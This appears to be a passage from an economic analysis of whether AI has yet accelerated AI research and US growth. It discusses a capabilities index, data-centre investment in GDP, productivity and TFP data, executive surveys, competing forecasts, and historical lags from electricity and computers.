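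The steady trend has other possible explanations. AI may write most of the code but contribute little to the choice of experiments, or the companies may lack the computing power to test more ideas. New models also take months to develop, so those released in 2026 partly reflect research from before the best coding agents existed. The index could also hide an acceleration, because a point is a statistical unit, and a ten-point gain may be worth more to a laboratory today than it was in 2024.

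The steady trend also casts some doubt on the estimate that each point on the index has raised research productivity by 9%, which was already below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. At 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point would multiply research effort almost fourfold, on top of the yearly tripling from more staff and chips. If effort had grown nearly twelvefold a year while algorithmic efficiency only tripled, the return to research, λ/β, would be about 0.45 instead of 1. So either research on AI gets harder faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, or AI has helped less than engineers report, or the benefits have yet to reach released models. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would help distinguish these explanations.

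### Data centres and GDP

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, according to Financial Express's *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). Growth rose to 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

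The bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.4%. New data on software prices account for much of the upward revision to investment, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). A lower estimate of prices raises real GDP for the same spending. The bureau planned another estimate for 23 December.

Spending on AI has contributed to growth. Investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate (Boston 25 News, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that AI-related technology investment added half a percentage point to American growth in 2025 (Gulf News, *IMF says AI could transform economic policy*, 2026).

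Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it productively. Imported chips reduce this effect because statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, the project adds only $40 million to American GDP. Putzier (2026), in *US-Wirtschaft wächst im dritten Quartal um 3,4 Prozent*, reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will reach 1.9% of American GDP, with much of the money going on imported chips.

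The boost to growth also ends when investment stops rising faster than the rest of the economy. If AI investment rises from 1% of GDP to 2% in a year, it can add about a percentage point to growth that year, before subtracting imports. If it then stays at 2%, it adds almost nothing to growth the next year. After that, data centres speed up growth only if the computing they do makes the rest of the economy more productive.

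### Productivity without faster technology

US output per hour worked has recently grown faster than it did for most of the past two decades. The San Francisco Fed's *FedViews* (2026) reports recent growth of 2.5% a year in the business sector, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004. The increase began before AI could have had much effect. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives average growth of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

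More equipment per worker could explain the whole increase in labor productivity growth. If capital receives 40% of income, annual growth in capital per worker has to rise by 2.5 percentage points to raise annual labor productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.5%. Economists need to measure total factor productivity (TFP) to find out whether technology has also improved.

Ordinary TFP also rises and falls with the business cycle. If a bakery runs its ovens two more hours a day because orders are strong, it produces more bread with the same ovens, and the accounts may record the extra output as better technology. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series therefore adjusts for how hard people work and how many hours a week firms run their equipment.

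This adjusted TFP has not kept pace with labour productivity since 2022. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* concludes that workers have better tools but that the economy has not yet made the broader gains that TFP measures. Poleg's *Total factor productivity, utilization-adjusted* charts the same series up to June 2026 and finds no sustained acceleration since AI arrived. The construction boom may be holding the figure down, because a new data centre counts as capital before its owner has customers for all its chips.

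Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent increase probably has older causes. The IMF is more open to the idea that early use of AI contributed. Part of the increase may not be real. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) points out that official data on hours may leave out some unauthorised immigrants. If statisticians count these workers' output but miss their hours, productivity looks higher than it is.

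Many firms use AI, but few report large benefits. The Atlanta Fed and its partners surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. According to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*, 78% of the American firms used at least one AI technology. Across all four countries, 89% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their labour productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. This is compatible with the 78% figure because a firm counts as a user even if it uses AI only occasionally.

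The executives expected a larger gain, 1.4%, over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%. Monsanto's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis in which about 95% of company leaders' statements to investors about AI and productivity concerned the future, compared with 74% of their other statements about productivity.

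### How the five positions compare with the data

The weak-link view best fits the evidence from software, where gains shrink at almost every step towards the user. But those who expect explosive growth predict the same pattern as long as people still do much of the work, and no industry has yet automated the remaining steps.

MacAskill and Moorhouse can cite mathematics, a field without experiments, where AI has produced many results at once. Their forecast is also compatible with flat TFP, because in their calculation total research effort hardly changes until AI does nearly as much research as people. But the economics papers give reason for caution. If most of the work done by AI copies contains severe errors, the number of copies that the world's chips can run overstates AI research effort.

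Erdil and Barnett expected AI to transform ordinary work before research. So far, AI has changed programming, including the programming in AI research, far more than it has changed the average firm. But they expected large gains only once AI can handle the messy parts of real jobs, so ordinary work could still be transformed before research is. Recent productivity growth seems to come more from capital than from better technology, which fits their emphasis on investment.

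In the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, annual growth would rise by about 1.4 percentage points if AI did 1% of the economy's production tasks and the AI workforce grew tenfold a year. Labour productivity growth has risen by about one percentage point, but the rise came too early for AI to be the main cause. AI's share of tasks is therefore probably still well below 1%, or the AI workforce is growing by less than tenfold a year, or the tasks humans do already limit total output. In their simulation, progress in AI software also accelerates before anything else, but the capabilities index shows no sign of this yet.

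Trammell's argument that GDP can miss the benefits of new goods is harder to test. If new apps had large uncounted benefits, total app use would probably have risen. But data from app marketplaces leave out what people gain from asking a chatbot for medical advice or help with homework. The revision to third-quarter GDP also shows how much measured growth can depend on the price of software.

### Why the effect may take years to appear

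Earlier inventions took decades to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories made their largest gains from electricity in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to factory design. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts and shafts that drove the machines. They gained far more once each machine had its own motor and could be placed where it suited the work.

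Computers followed a similar course. Companies invested heavily in them from the 1970s, but productivity growth stayed low until the 1990s. Fortune (2026) compares this delay with the present. Research has found that computers raised productivity only where companies also reorganised work, trained staff and let more people make decisions. The boom that followed lasted nine years. Productivity grew by 3.3% a year instead of 1.5%, which left output per hour about 17% higher than it would otherwise have been.

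AI could spread faster because people can use it on computers they already own and give it instructions in ordinary language. But even the software company with unlimited access needed ten months to double its output of code, and hospitals or building firms would have much more to reorganise. The comparison with electricity and computers is also biased, since people remember these inventions because they eventually had large effects. In its early years, a technology with a delayed effect looks the same as one that will never have much effect.

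Smaller accelerations in growth take more years of data to detect. Suppose adjusted TFP growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point from year to year, for reasons unrelated to AI. An acceleration of three points would then be detectable within a year, while one point would take about four years and half a point about 16. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07 points a year, which would take about 900 years to detect in this way.
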